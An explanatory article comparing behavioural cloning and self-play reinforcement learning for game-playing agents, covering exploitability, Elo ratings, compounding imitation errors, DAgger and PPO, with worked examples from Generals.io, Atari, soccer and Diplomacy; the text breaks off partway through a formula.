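# Learning to play games from human demonstrations or by trial and error: cost, reward design and unseen opponents

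## Games, policies and the two ways of learning to play

A computer program can learn to play a game by copying people, which is called imitation learning. Engineers train a neural network on recordings of human games to predict the move the human made in each situation. A program can also learn by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning (RL). It plays many games, often against itself, and a training procedure makes the moves that led to good results more likely. Developers often combine the two, usually starting with imitation learning and then using RL.

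Most programs in this field are trained for a single game, but general-purpose AI models now play games too. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games without written instructions. The paper treats playing one game well and transferring to another game as separate achievements. The choice between copying human play and practising matters most for playing one game well.

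### Writing a game down

Games are usually described formally as Markov games, which go back to work by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley in 1953. In *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), Littman trained programs on one example, a toy version of soccer. Two players stand on a four-by-five grid, and one has the ball.

The *state* is everything that matters about the situation at one moment. In Littman's game, that is where each player stands and who has the ball, which makes 760 possible states. The *actions* are moving north, south, east or west, and standing still. Both players choose an action at the same time, and the *transition* rule then gives the next state, sometimes with an element of chance. Here, the computer carries out the two moves in random order, and a player who tries to walk into the other's square stays put and loses the ball. The *reward*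 is a number that each player receives after each step, such as +1 for scoring a goal and −1 for conceding one.

In many games, players cannot see the whole state and instead receive *observations*. In Generals.io, an online strategy game, players grow armies on a grid and try to capture each other's base. Each player sees only the cells they own and the adjacent cells, plus a scoreboard with everyone's total land and army. A good player has to remember what they saw earlier and guess at the rest.

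A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For the soccer game, the policy fits in a table with 760 rows and five columns. Bigger games need a neural network. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a network with about 15 million parameters. On the largest board, it assigns probabilities to 4,761 combinations of cell and move.

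Policies use probabilities because a player sometimes has to be unpredictable. In some soccer positions, a defender who knows what the attacker will do can block the attack forever, so the attacker has to choose at random between standing still and stepping aside.

An *episode* is one complete play of the game, from the opening position to the end. The *value* of a state for player $i$ is the total reward that this player can expect from there on:

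$$V_i^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, r_i(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the policies of all the players together, $a_t$ for the actions they all take at step $t$, and $\gamma$ for a discount that makes later rewards count less. Littman set it to 0.9, so a goal ten steps away is worth about 0.35 of a goal now. If the only reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss at the end, and there are no draws and no discount, the value is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, so a value of 0.5 means winning 75% of the time.

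The $\pi$ in that formula includes every player's policy. A policy therefore has a value only against particular opponents or with particular partners, which causes most of the difficulty in comparing the two ways of learning.

### Recorded games in, or a simulator and a reward in

Imitation learning starts from demonstrations, which are recordings of the situations a player faced and the actions the player took. The simplest form, behavioural cloning, trains a network to predict the player's action in each situation by adjusting it until it gives that action high probability. Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, did this for Generals.io. They began with 347,000 recorded games and kept 16,320, removing very long games, games on old versions of the rules and games without a highly rated player, among others. Three hours of training on one graphics processor (GPU)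 produced a policy that could beat mediocre players. Straka and Schmid found this policy narrow and easy to exploit. A clone's small mistakes tend to carry it into situations that its demonstrators never met, where it has no examples to copy.

Reinforcement learning needs a reward and a simulator, a program that applies the rules of the game quickly, but no recordings of human play. The agent that Straka and colleagues trained a year later began with random moves, played both sides of every game, and received +1 for winning and −1 for losing. After seven days of training on four GPUs, they put it on the game's public ranking ladder, where it finished first in all ten weekly standings over two months. It won 189 games and lost 67 against the player whom the community regards as the best of all time.

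Those two results are not a clean comparison, because the networks, computing budgets and simulators all differed. They do show that the methods optimise different things. Cloning trains a policy to predict what people do, and a policy can do that well and still lose. RL trains a policy to get good results, and the policy may play in ways that no person would.

### Opponents, partners and players who are both

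In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess or two-player poker, whatever one player gains the other loses. In a cooperative game, such as the card game Hanabi, all players share one score. Mixed-interest games fall between the two, because players have reasons both to help and to hurt each other. Generals.io covers much of this range with one set of rules. One against one is zero-sum, two against two adds an ally who wins or loses with you, and a free-for-all has mixed interests. The standard research example of mixed interests is the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players compete for a map and need support from others to make much progress.

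How useful human data is depends on the kind of game. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that in two-player zero-sum games, sound methods of self-play (RL in which the opponent is the learner's own current or earlier policy) converge to a way of playing that, in a balanced game, does not lose on average to anyone. Given enough computing power, human games are therefore unnecessary. In games that involve cooperation, self-play has no such guarantee, even with unlimited computing power. Bakhtin and colleagues give the example of agents that learn from scratch to talk to each other, which would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

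The same thing can happen in a smaller game, where two people must each go to the station or the café without talking, and both score 1 if they meet and 0 if they do not. An agent trained by self-play may learn to go to the station, which earns a perfect score with a copy of itself. But if everybody in town goes to the café, that agent scores 0 with every human, while even a crude agent trained to copy the locals scores 1.

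### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

Rock-paper-scissors is enough to define the remaining terms. A win is worth +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Take a player who picks rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The player's average score depends on what the opponent does:

| Opponent always plays | Calculation | Player's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.50 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) | 0 |
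| Paper | 0.50 × (−1) + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 | −0.25 |
| Scissors | 0.50 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) + 0.25 × 0 | +0.25 |

Always playing paper is the *best response* to this player, meaning the policy that scores highest against it. An opponent who mixes the three moves gets an average of their results, so mixing cannot gain more than 0.25 a game. This 0.25 is the player's *exploitability*, the amount a best-responding opponent gains.

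A player who picks each move a third of the time scores 0 on average against any opponent and has an exploitability of zero. When both players do this, neither can gain by changing only their own policy, which is the definition of a *Nash equilibrium*.

Theory papers often use the name Nash gap for the same idea, extended to any number of players. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, define it as the most that any one player could gain by switching to a best response while the others carry on as before:

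$$\text{NashGap}(\pi) = \max_i \left( V_i^{\pi_i^*,\, \pi_{-i}} - V_i^{\pi} \right)$$

Here $\pi_i^*$ is player $i$'s best response and $\pi_{-i}$ is the other players' policies. If both players favour rock as above, each scores 0 on average. Either could score 0.25 by switching to paper, so the gap is 0.25.

A gap of zero protects a player against strangers only in two-player zero-sum games. In the meeting game, "both go to the station" is a Nash equilibrium with a gap of zero, but a player who goes to the station will meet no one if everyone else in town goes to the café.

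Measuring exploitability exactly requires computing the best response over the whole game. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, released code that does this for five large games and used it to compare learning methods over more than 7,000 training runs. For bigger games, researchers freeze the policy and train a challenger to beat it. The challenger's score is only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better challenger may exist. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) used such a challenger and also had expert humans play repeatedly against six copies of the agent.

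### Elo ratings, and why a strong record can hide a weak policy

Most published results come instead as win rates or Elo ratings. The Elo system, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, gives each player a number and predicts results from the difference:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to win about 64% of games, and a 200-point lead raises that to about 76%. After each game, a player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected result. With the common step size of 32, a player gains about 24 points for beating someone rated 200 points higher and about 8 for beating someone rated 200 points lower. In the ratings that Straka and Schmid computed for Generals.io programs, their final agent was rated 2052 and the behavioural clone it was developed from was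 rated 1874. That gap corresponds to an expected win rate of 74%, and the agent won 73.6% of 2,000 games against the clone.

A rating describes results within one pool of players and assumes that skill can be measured on a single scale. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows how both properties can mislead. A player that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors all receive the same rating, so Elo predicts an even contest between paper and rock, though paper always wins. A player's rating can also rise without any change in how it plays. If two more rock players join the pool, paper wins three of its four pairings and gets the highest rating. Real programs can also beat each other in a cycle. Among three Go programs in the paper's data, two of them versions of AlphaGo, the first beat the second 70% of the time, the second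 beat the third every time, and the third beat the first 60% of the time. Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

A win rate is an average over the opponents a policy has faced, while exploitability measures how badly it could do against any possible opponent. Littman's soccer experiment shows the difference clearly. He trained four policies for a million steps each. Two used Q-learning, a standard RL method that estimates how good each action is and takes the best one, and two used his own variant, minimax-Q, which plans for the opponent's most damaging reply. He then froze each policy and trained a challenger against it.

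| Policy | Trained against | Games won against a random player | Games won against its challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Random player | 99.4% | 0% |
| Q-learning | Another Q-learner | 99.5% | 0% |
| Minimax-Q | Random player | 99.3% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q | Another minimax-Q learner | 99.3% | 37.5% |

The third column gives no clear ranking of these policies, but the last column clearly separates Q-learning from minimax-Q. Q-learning settles on one fixed action per state, and every fixed attack in this game has a perfect defence. The minimax-Q policies were far harder to beat, but they had not finished learning, since a perfect policy would break even with its challenger and they did not.

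This also happens to strong players in complex games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents against KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human. Those opponents won more than 97% of their games against it without playing Go well.

A policy with low exploitability can miss chances to beat weak opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium player earns nothing on average against an opponent who always plays rock, while a player who always chooses paper wins a point every game. Average score is the more useful measure when a policy will face a fixed group of ordinary players, and exploitability is more useful when an opponent has the time and motive to look for a weakness.

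### Three points of comparison

*Cost* is the easiest to measure, though the two methods need different resources. Imitation needs recordings of competent players, which are free for a popular online game but may not exist for a new one. RL needs a fast simulator and a lot of computing power.

*Reward design* means choosing the numerical rewards that an agent learns to maximize. Bergerault and colleagues point out that imitation avoids this step because the demonstrations already reflect the players' aims. In RL, somebody has to choose the rewards. If the only reward is +1 for winning, an untrained agent making random moves in a long game may almost never win, which leaves it nothing to learn from. With several players, the designer must also decide how to divide the credit.

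*Unseen opponents* are the hardest to test. A clone trains only on the situations in its recordings, and a self-play agent trains only against the opponents its own training produces. The fair test for either is a held-out opponent, which the developers kept out of training. A high score against familiar opponents does little to predict the result of that test.

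## Copying human play: how behavioural cloning works and how its errors grow

Behavioural cloning turns playing into prediction, so it depends on well-prepared recordings, and many of a clone's faults begin there.

### From recordings to training examples

Online strategy games often store each match as a list of moves, which a simulator can replay to recover every position. Commercial video games rarely store such lists, so researchers record the screen along with the player's keyboard and mouse inputs. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, had experienced players record more than 8,300 hours of 3D games at 20 frames a second, which gave over 650 million pairs of image and action.

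Public gameplay videos are far more plentiful, but most do not show which buttons the player pressed. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) uses videos that do. Some streamers and speedrunners display a small picture of a gamepad in a corner of the video, with the pressed buttons lit up, and the researchers collected 71,000 hours of such footage. Their software finds the picture by comparing 25 frames from each video with about 300 gamepad templates. A separate network, trained on 8 million artificial frames with known inputs, then reads the buttons and joystick positions from pairs of consecutive frames. On test recordings with known inputs, it got 96% of button states right, and its joystick readings had an R² of 0.84, where 1 would be perfect.

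The training input has to match what the player could see. In a game with hidden information such as Generals.io, the replay contains both sides' armies, and engineers must remove whatever the player's screen did not show. Otherwise the network comes to rely on enemy positions it will not have in a real game. Magne and colleagues similarly masked the gamepad picture in the corner of the image, because a network could read the player's actions from it.

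Much smaller mismatches also matter. Early models by Yue and colleagues did well on recorded data and badly in live games. They traced part of the difference to video compression, which affects recordings but not live play, and part to the use of two image-resizing programs whose results look the same to the eye. They narrowed the gap by using identical resizing code in training and play, and by adding random blur, noise and colour changes to the training images.

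People need a fraction of a second to react, so the action recorded with an image is often a response to an earlier one. Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki (2020), in *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games*, moved the recorded actions back in time before training. On recordings of five Atari games, this clearly raised scores in three, most of all with a shift of five frames, or 83 milliseconds. They recommend matching each action with the image from about 100 milliseconds earlier.

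Recording equipment adds its own delay. When the Chinese company ByteDance built the game-playing model *Game-TARS* (2025), its engineers found that recorded actions arrived later than the frames they belonged to. The frame paired with an action then already shows the action's effect, so a network can learn to infer the action from its effect, which doesn't help when it has to act first. The engineers corrected the timing by tracking the mouse cursor on the screen and matching its movement to the recorded mouse signal.

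How well a clone plays depends partly on whose play it copies. In the Atari game Q\*bert, a clone by Kanervisto and colleagues scored barely above random play when trained on all 1,136 recorded games, and over 20% of the human level when trained on the best 5%. In Space Invaders, training on the best two games gave about the same score as training on all 905 (193 points against 190). Variety still helps in complicated games. In a Doom deathmatch with many kinds of enemies and weapons, a clone trained on three players' combined recordings beat a clone of any one of them. Filtering by skill also leaves few examples of getting out of trouble, because strong players seldom get into it.

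Training data also needs adjusting for idle and repeated actions. When Magne and colleagues trained on all their footage, the model did nothing too often. They then kept only the segments in which the player was pressing something at least half the time, which left 55% of the data, or about 40,000 hours. In ByteDance's recordings, over 90% of actions repeated the one before. A network can predict such data well by repeating the previous action, but it will miss the moments when the player switched to a different one. The engineers kept idle frames, since waiting is sometimes the right move, but halved the weight of each further repetition. If a player holds a key for five frames, those frames have weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, so together they count for less than two frames.

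### What training minimises

With the pairs ready, training searches for the policy with the smallest negative log-likelihood, also known as log loss:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi}\; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi(a_i \mid o_i)$$

Here $o_i$ is what the player saw in example $i$, $a_i$ is the action the player took, and $N$ is the number of examples. If the network gave the player's action a probability of 0.9, that example adds 0.11 to the sum. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes add the most.

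The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the players' frequencies. If 70% of players attack in some position and 30% retreat, the ideal clone attacks with probability 0.7. That can be a good prediction and bad play. Suppose half the drivers in a racing game pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. A network that outputs a single steering angle, and trains to be close on average, steers straight into the obstacle. A network that outputs probabilities keeps the two options apart, but if it draws a new action 20 times a second, it may start left and then swerve right. NitroGen reduces this problem by producing 16 actions at a time. (Its loss, flow matching, trains the network to turn random noise into the player's sequence of actions.)

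Some players are also easier to copy than others. In one Doom scenario, where the player has to collect medical kits to stay alive, all three of Kanervisto and colleagues' players got the highest possible score, about 21 points, in every recorded game. Their clones averaged between 4 and 11 points, depending on which player they copied.

Players also have plans that the screen does not show. Yue and colleagues put their model in a maze from the shooter Quake, where the player must press three red buttons to unlock a door. Without instructions, the model consistently failed to press all three. Walking past a button looks almost the same in a recording as pressing it, so missing one barely affects the loss. The model succeeded much more often when given the text "press the red button".

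ByteDance had players say their thoughts aloud at least three times a minute and added the transcripts to the training data. Some players stopped playing while they talked, so much of the reasoning was paired with frames in which nothing happened. Knowing a player's goals does help models predict what the player will do next. In *GameHorizon Suite*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions. Written descriptions of the player's goals over the following minutes raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points over images alone.

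Extra information can also mislead a clone, a problem called *causal confusion*. A car's brake light is on whenever the driver is braking, so a network given the light as input can predict braking from the light instead of the road. Kanervisto and colleagues describe a similar case in Doom, where firing the plasma gun leaves a blue flash on the screen. The flash predicts firing well, so the clone fires because it has just fired. To reduce this risk, they gave their clones no past frames or actions, which also left the clones without any memory.

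### How one mistake leads to more

Even an accurate clone makes mistakes, and in a game each move affects the situations that follow. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how much worse the clone can perform as a result.

Take a game of $T$ moves in which each move can cost at most 1 point, and an expert who always makes the same move in the same situation. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the chance that the clone departs from the expert at move $t$, measured in the situations that the expert meets, and let $\epsilon$ be the average over all moves. Until its first mistake, the clone has played exactly as the expert would, so it is still on familiar ground. The chance that its first mistake comes at move $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_t$. After that mistake, it may be somewhere the expert never went, and $\epsilon$ gives no information about how it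 plays there. In the worst case it loses a point on every remaining move, which is at most $T$ points. Adding this up over all moves gives

$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t \cdot T \;=\; T^2\epsilon$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost, $\hat\pi$ the clone and $\pi^*$ the expert.

A game of 100 moves with a 1% chance of a mistake at each move shows the size of the effect. The clone gets through the first $t$ moves without a mistake with probability $0.99^t$. If one mistake ruins every move from then on, the expected number of lost moves is

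$$\sum_{t=1}^{100} \left(1 - 0.99^t\right) \approx 37$$

If the clone can repair each mistake at once, it loses only the mistaken moves themselves, which is 100 × 0.01 = 1 on average. The same calculation for other cases gives:

| Moves in the game | Error rate per move | Moves lost if mistakes are beyond repair | Moves lost if the clone repairs each at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 37 | 1 |
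| 200 | 1% | 114 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 0.1% | 18.8 | 0.2 |

At the lower error rate, doubling the game's length nearly quadruples the loss if mistakes cannot be corrected, but only doubles it if they can.

The bound for the first row is 100 moves, well above 37, because it also covers cases where all the mistakes come early. *Two-Player Games* (Janson, 2024), a set of slides for a Harvard course, gives an example with three states. From the start, the expert moves to a good state and stays there, earning 1 point a move, or 99 points in a game of 100 moves. The clone copies the expert perfectly in the good state. Its only mistakes are on the first move, and they can take it to a bad state that the expert never visits, so it has no example of how to leave. If it gets the first move wrong in every game, its average error rate over 100 moves is 1%, and it scores 0.

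The cost grows only in proportion to the length of the game if two conditions hold. The clone's error rate has to be low in the situations that the clone itself reaches, and one wrong move must not cost much when expert play follows it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write $u$ for the most that one such move can cost, which gives

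$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\epsilon$$

with $\epsilon$ now measured in the clone's own situations. A racing driver who drifts wide can steer back within a few moves, so $u$ is a small constant. In a game where one blunder loses everything, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again.

Both bounds assume that the rest of the game, including the opponents, does not change. An opponent who plays differently from those in the recordings can push a clone into unfamiliar situations even when the clone has made no mistake.

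### Asking the expert about the clone's own situations

More recordings of the same kind do not necessarily solve this. Ross and colleagues tested cloning in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space, where a badly steered kart falls off. Adding more laps by the human expert did not make a plain clone fall less often. The expert's laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake.

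Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train a clone on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the clone play, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of them.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data, train a new clone on everything, and go back to step 2.

With one lap, or about 1,000 images, per round, the DAgger kart almost never fell off after five rounds, and never did after 15. In a second test, on Super Mario Bros., the plain clone often got stuck against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped from further away and the clone had never seen a player standing right in front of one. DAgger clones got into that position in early rounds, were given the correct action, and learned to jump out. The best of them travelled about 3,030 units per stage, out of a full length of around 4,200 to 4,300. In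 that version, the expert controlled a share of the moves that halved every round, which kept the early clones from filling the dataset with thousands of images of Mario standing still.

DAgger's guarantee is linear in $T$. It has the form $uT\epsilon_N$ plus a constant, where $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest error that any single policy of the chosen type could reach over all the situations collected in $N$ rounds. If no policy of that type can imitate the expert in the unusual situations the clone reaches, $\epsilon_N$ is high and the guarantee is weak.

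The practical difficulty is finding an expert to query. In the Mario test, the expert was a planning program that could see the game's internal state and be queried any number of times, which is impossible with a collection of old replays. *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning* (2020) describes a competition entry made with no expert available and under rules that forbade extra data. The entry was a plain clone, and it came fifth among ten finalists, out of 40 participants in all.

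Yue and colleagues used a cheaper variation. A person watched the model play, took over when it got stuck, steered it back to a sensible position and then handed back control. The researchers trained only on the human's actions in these recordings, which made up less than 1% of their data.

### Why long games need not be so costly

For years the $T^2$ bound was the standard argument against plain cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the bound is too pessimistic for clones that minimise log loss. The paper limits the chance that the clone departs from the expert anywhere in a game, instead of at each move. If the clone departs from the expert in one game in 100, it loses on average at most 1% of the largest possible total reward, however long the game is.

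The ordinary cloning loss already controls this chance. The log-probability of a whole game is the sum of the log-probabilities of its moves, plus terms for the rules of the game, which are the same for every policy. So a clone that minimises log loss move by move is also fitting whole games. For an expert who always makes the same move in the same situation, the clone's shortfall in reward is, up to a constant factor, at most

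$$\frac{R \,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of recorded games, $R$ is the largest total reward in a game, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that the network could represent, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. If a game gives 1 point for a win and nothing else, $R$ is 1 and the length of the game drops out. If it gives a point for every move, $R$ equals $T$ and the shortfall grows linearly.

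This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's bound, which starts from a given error rate per move. Foster and colleagues calculate how many recorded games the clone needs. A clone with a 1% error rate per move makes at least one mistake in about 63% of 100-move games, so it needs more data.

Their result depends on some strong conditions:

- The expert's policy has to be one that the network can represent.
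- The same network must choose every move. If there is a separate policy for each move, $\log|\Pi|$ itself grows with $T$, and the quadratic cost returns in games that give a point per move.
- The expert has to be predictable. If the expert plays at random some of the time, the guaranteed shortfall shrinks more slowly, with the square root of the number of games.

Foster and colleagues also prove that asking the expert for moves during training, as DAgger does, cannot improve the worst-case guarantee without further assumptions. It can still help in particular problems, for example when the expert's move in a position it would rarely reach shows how it plays elsewhere.

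Clones of human players often break the first condition. Yue and colleagues' model receives the game as an image of 192 by 192 pixels, and NitroGen chooses its actions from a single frame, while the player saw the full screen and remembered the last ten minutes. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that cannot copy the expert everywhere. Such a learner will make some mistakes, and it has to interact with the game to find out which ones do the most harm. Recordings alone may therefore be enough when the clone has the same information as the player, but there is much less reason to trust them otherwise.

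### What clones have achieved

In 2020, Kanervisto and colleagues tested plain cloning on twelve games, using a small network that took screen images as input and output button presses. For the six modern games, two people recorded half an hour of play each. Results for six of the twelve games are below. For the Atari games, the clone's score is the best across several dataset sizes and time shifts, and the human score is the average of the top 5% of recorded games.

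| Game | Random play | Clone | Human | Share of the gap between random and human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert (Atari) | 163 | 9,692 | 23,464 | 41% |
| Space Invaders (Atari) | 159 | 565 | 1,776 | 25% |
| BeamNG.drive | 28 | 477 | 3,525 | 13% |
| Ms. Pac-Man (Atari) | 173 | 812 | 12,903 | 5% |
| Boson X | 0 | 2.4 | 171 | 1% |
| Video Pinball (Atari) | 22,622 | 21,715 | 34,880 | Below random |

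The clones learned the basics. In BeamNG.drive, a driving game, the clone accelerated and steered the right way but kept hitting the walls. In Crypt of the NecroDancer, the clone attacked nearby enemies but often threw away its weapon.

An hour of play is very little data, and later projects used far more. By 2022, a clone for the shooter Counter-Strike: Global Offensive had trained on 95 hours scraped from public servers, plus smaller sets of expert play. *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* then tested whether larger networks and more data would bring clones closer to their experts. Scores rose steadily with scale, first on Atari games and then on the very difficult dungeon game NetHack.

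A single cloned model can now play many games. NitroGen trained on 40,000 hours of gameplay from more than 1,000 games. Without extra training for each game, it completed a fair share of 30 test tasks in ten commercial games. It did about as well in levels that change with every playthrough as in fixed levels that it might have memorised.

The researchers also measured transfer to unseen games. They trained the model with one game left out, continued training it on a limited amount of data from that game, and compared it with an identical network trained from scratch on the same data. The pretrained model's success rate was on average 10% higher in a dungeon game seen from above and 25% higher in a 3D action role-playing game. These are relative gains, so a 10% gain would raise a success rate from 40% to 44%. Pretraining mostly helped with skills that many games share. With 30 hours of data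 from the role-playing game, the gain was 52% on combat tasks, 25% on navigation and only 5% on tasks specific to that game.

ByteDance built Game-TARS by further training a general image-and-text model on more than 20,000 hours of gameplay. It roughly doubled the best earlier model's success rate on tasks in Minecraft, which was well represented in its training data. In web games that were not in its training data, it played nearly as well as people who were also new to them. It also beat the general-purpose models of its time, including GPT-5, in a Doom-based shooting test.

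A clone that transfers well to new games may still not be robust to new opponents. NitroGen's combat tasks are fights against game-controlled enemies, which do not study the player and change their approach. A clone could therefore do well in many unfamiliar games of this kind and still lose to a person who works out its habits.

Yue and colleagues measured how the benefit of data tails off. They trained their largest model, with 1.2 billion parameters, on between 6% and 100% of about 7,000 hours of play. The test loss, which measures how badly the model predicts keyboard presses on unseen recordings, followed a power law in the number of training frames $D$:

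$$L(D) = 1.111 + \left(\frac{17}{D}\right)^{0.2336}$$

More data would not lower the floor of 1.111. Each doubling of the data cuts the part above it by about 15%, so halving that part takes about 19 times as much data.

A lower loss does not guarantee better play. In Kanervisto and colleagues' experiments, the training loss kept falling long after scores stopped improving. Wang and colleagues found a closer link between prediction and play in a 2026 comparison, where models that scored higher on GameHorizon's multiple-choice questions also tended to complete more tasks in Minecraft. In Yue and colleagues' tests, the largest model won a simple shooting game by the widest margin, landing 37 more hits than it took, compared with 21 to 28 more for the smaller models. In a hovercraft race, though, it only tied with a model a quarter of its size.

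They also tested whether scale reduces causal confusion. They replaced some of the images in a recording with images from other scenes, kept the recorded actions, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If a model only continued its previous actions, its predictions would hardly change. Larger models and larger datasets produced bigger changes, except with very little data. This is good evidence that scale makes a clone depend more on the screen and less on its own last move. It does not show that the clone uses the right part of the screen, since a clone that fires whenever it sees a plasma flash would also change its predictions a lot when the images changed.

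### How far a copy can exceed its demonstrators

The cloning loss doesn't reward a clone for playing better than the people it copies, and the bounds above only limit how much worse it can play. The simplest way to get a better clone is to copy better players. A clone of the best 5% of players can beat the average player in the dataset, but there is no reason to expect it to beat the best players.

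A clone can play better than all its demonstrators if they make different mistakes. Suppose there are three possible moves, and each player picks the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. A clone that draws its moves from those probabilities also picks the best move 60% of the time, but a clone that always takes the most likely move picks the best one every time. If most players share a bad habit, though, the second clone makes the bad move every time. It is also predictable, which is a weakness in games like rock-paper-scissors. In practice, Kanervisto and colleagues got better results by drawing moves at random from the probabilities than by taking the most likely move.

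Developers can also use non-human demonstrators, such as the planning program in the Mario test. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) describes a policy trained only by cloning, on about 150 hours of synthetic demonstrations from Minecraft and Roblox. Such a clone is limited by the skill of whatever produced the demonstrations rather than by human skill.

Finding moves that no demonstrator plays takes some information about which moves win, and a recording of actions does not contain it.

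## Learning from wins and losses: how self-play works

The result of a game shows whether the play worked, which a recording of the moves alone does not. Reinforcement learning uses these results to update the policy. In self-play, the learner generates the results by playing both sides.

### One round of training

The Generals.io agent that Straka and colleagues trained in 2026 keeps close to the basic recipe. Its training repeated the same round tens of thousands of times:

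1. The current policy plays both sides of 512 games at once on each GPU, for 512 turns. It draws each move at random from its own probabilities, so it tries different moves in similar situations. Both sides' moves count, which gives 524,288 pairs of situation and action per GPU.
2. When a game ends, the winner gets +1 and the loser −1.
3. A *value network* estimates, for each situation, how the game will end on that scale from −1 to +1. Changes in the estimate show which moves turned out better or worse than expected.
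4. Training makes the better moves more likely and the worse ones less likely.
5. The program discards the data, and the changed policy starts the next round.

The third step matters because the result alone is a crude guide to which moves were good. Games in this training lasted about 730 turns on average, and a player can make hundreds of good moves and lose through one bad one. The value network gives feedback on each move. It learns from the same games by adjusting its estimates towards what happened later.

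The *advantage* of an action is how much better it turned out than the value network expected. Straka and colleagues' version starts from the change in the estimate at each turn:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $V$ is the value network's estimate, $r_t$ is the reward, which is zero until the game ends, and $\lambda$ is 0.9, so changes that come soon after a move count more than later ones. For the last four moves of a game that the player wins, the numbers might look like this:

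| Move | Estimate before the move | Change in estimate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | +0.3 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.4 | +0.2 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.6 | +0.4 (win) | 0.40 |

The second move gets a positive advantage, even though the value estimate fell after it, because the game then went well. With $\lambda$ at 0, its advantage would be −0.1, and the accuracy of that figure would depend entirely on the value network. With $\lambda$ at 1, its advantage would be the final result minus the value estimate before the move, or 0.5, and each move would get credit for everything that followed, including luck. Single advantage estimates are therefore noisy, and the method relies on averaging very many.

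This update also differs from behavioural cloning because it weights each move by its advantage. A policy that cloned its own games would raise the probability of every move it had played, and on average it would not change. The weighting shifts the policy towards moves that did better than expected.

### Changing the policy in small steps

The advantages describe games between two copies of the old policy. If the policy changes a lot, they no longer apply, and in self-play the opponent changes at the same time. Straka and colleagues use a common method for keeping the steps small, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It maximises

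$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\rho_t$ is the new policy's probability for the action divided by the old policy's. The clip function holds that ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, as here, the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

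Suppose the old policy gave a move a probability of 0.10 and the move has an advantage of +0.5. Raising the probability to 0.11 makes the ratio 1.1 and increases the move's term from 0.50 to 0.55. At 0.12 the term reaches 0.60, and raising the probability further doesn't increase it. For a move with a negative advantage, the term stops increasing once the move's probability has fallen by a fifth.

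The minimum in the formula deals with steps in the wrong direction. If a move with an advantage of −0.5 has become 50% more likely, the unclipped term is −0.75 and the clipped one is −0.60. The minimum is −0.75, so making the move less likely again still improves the objective.

Clipping removes the gain from large changes without forbidding them, because adjusting the network for one situation also shifts its probabilities in others.

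The full training objective, which the program maximises, adds two terms:

$$J(\theta) + \alpha\, H(\pi) - \beta\, D$$

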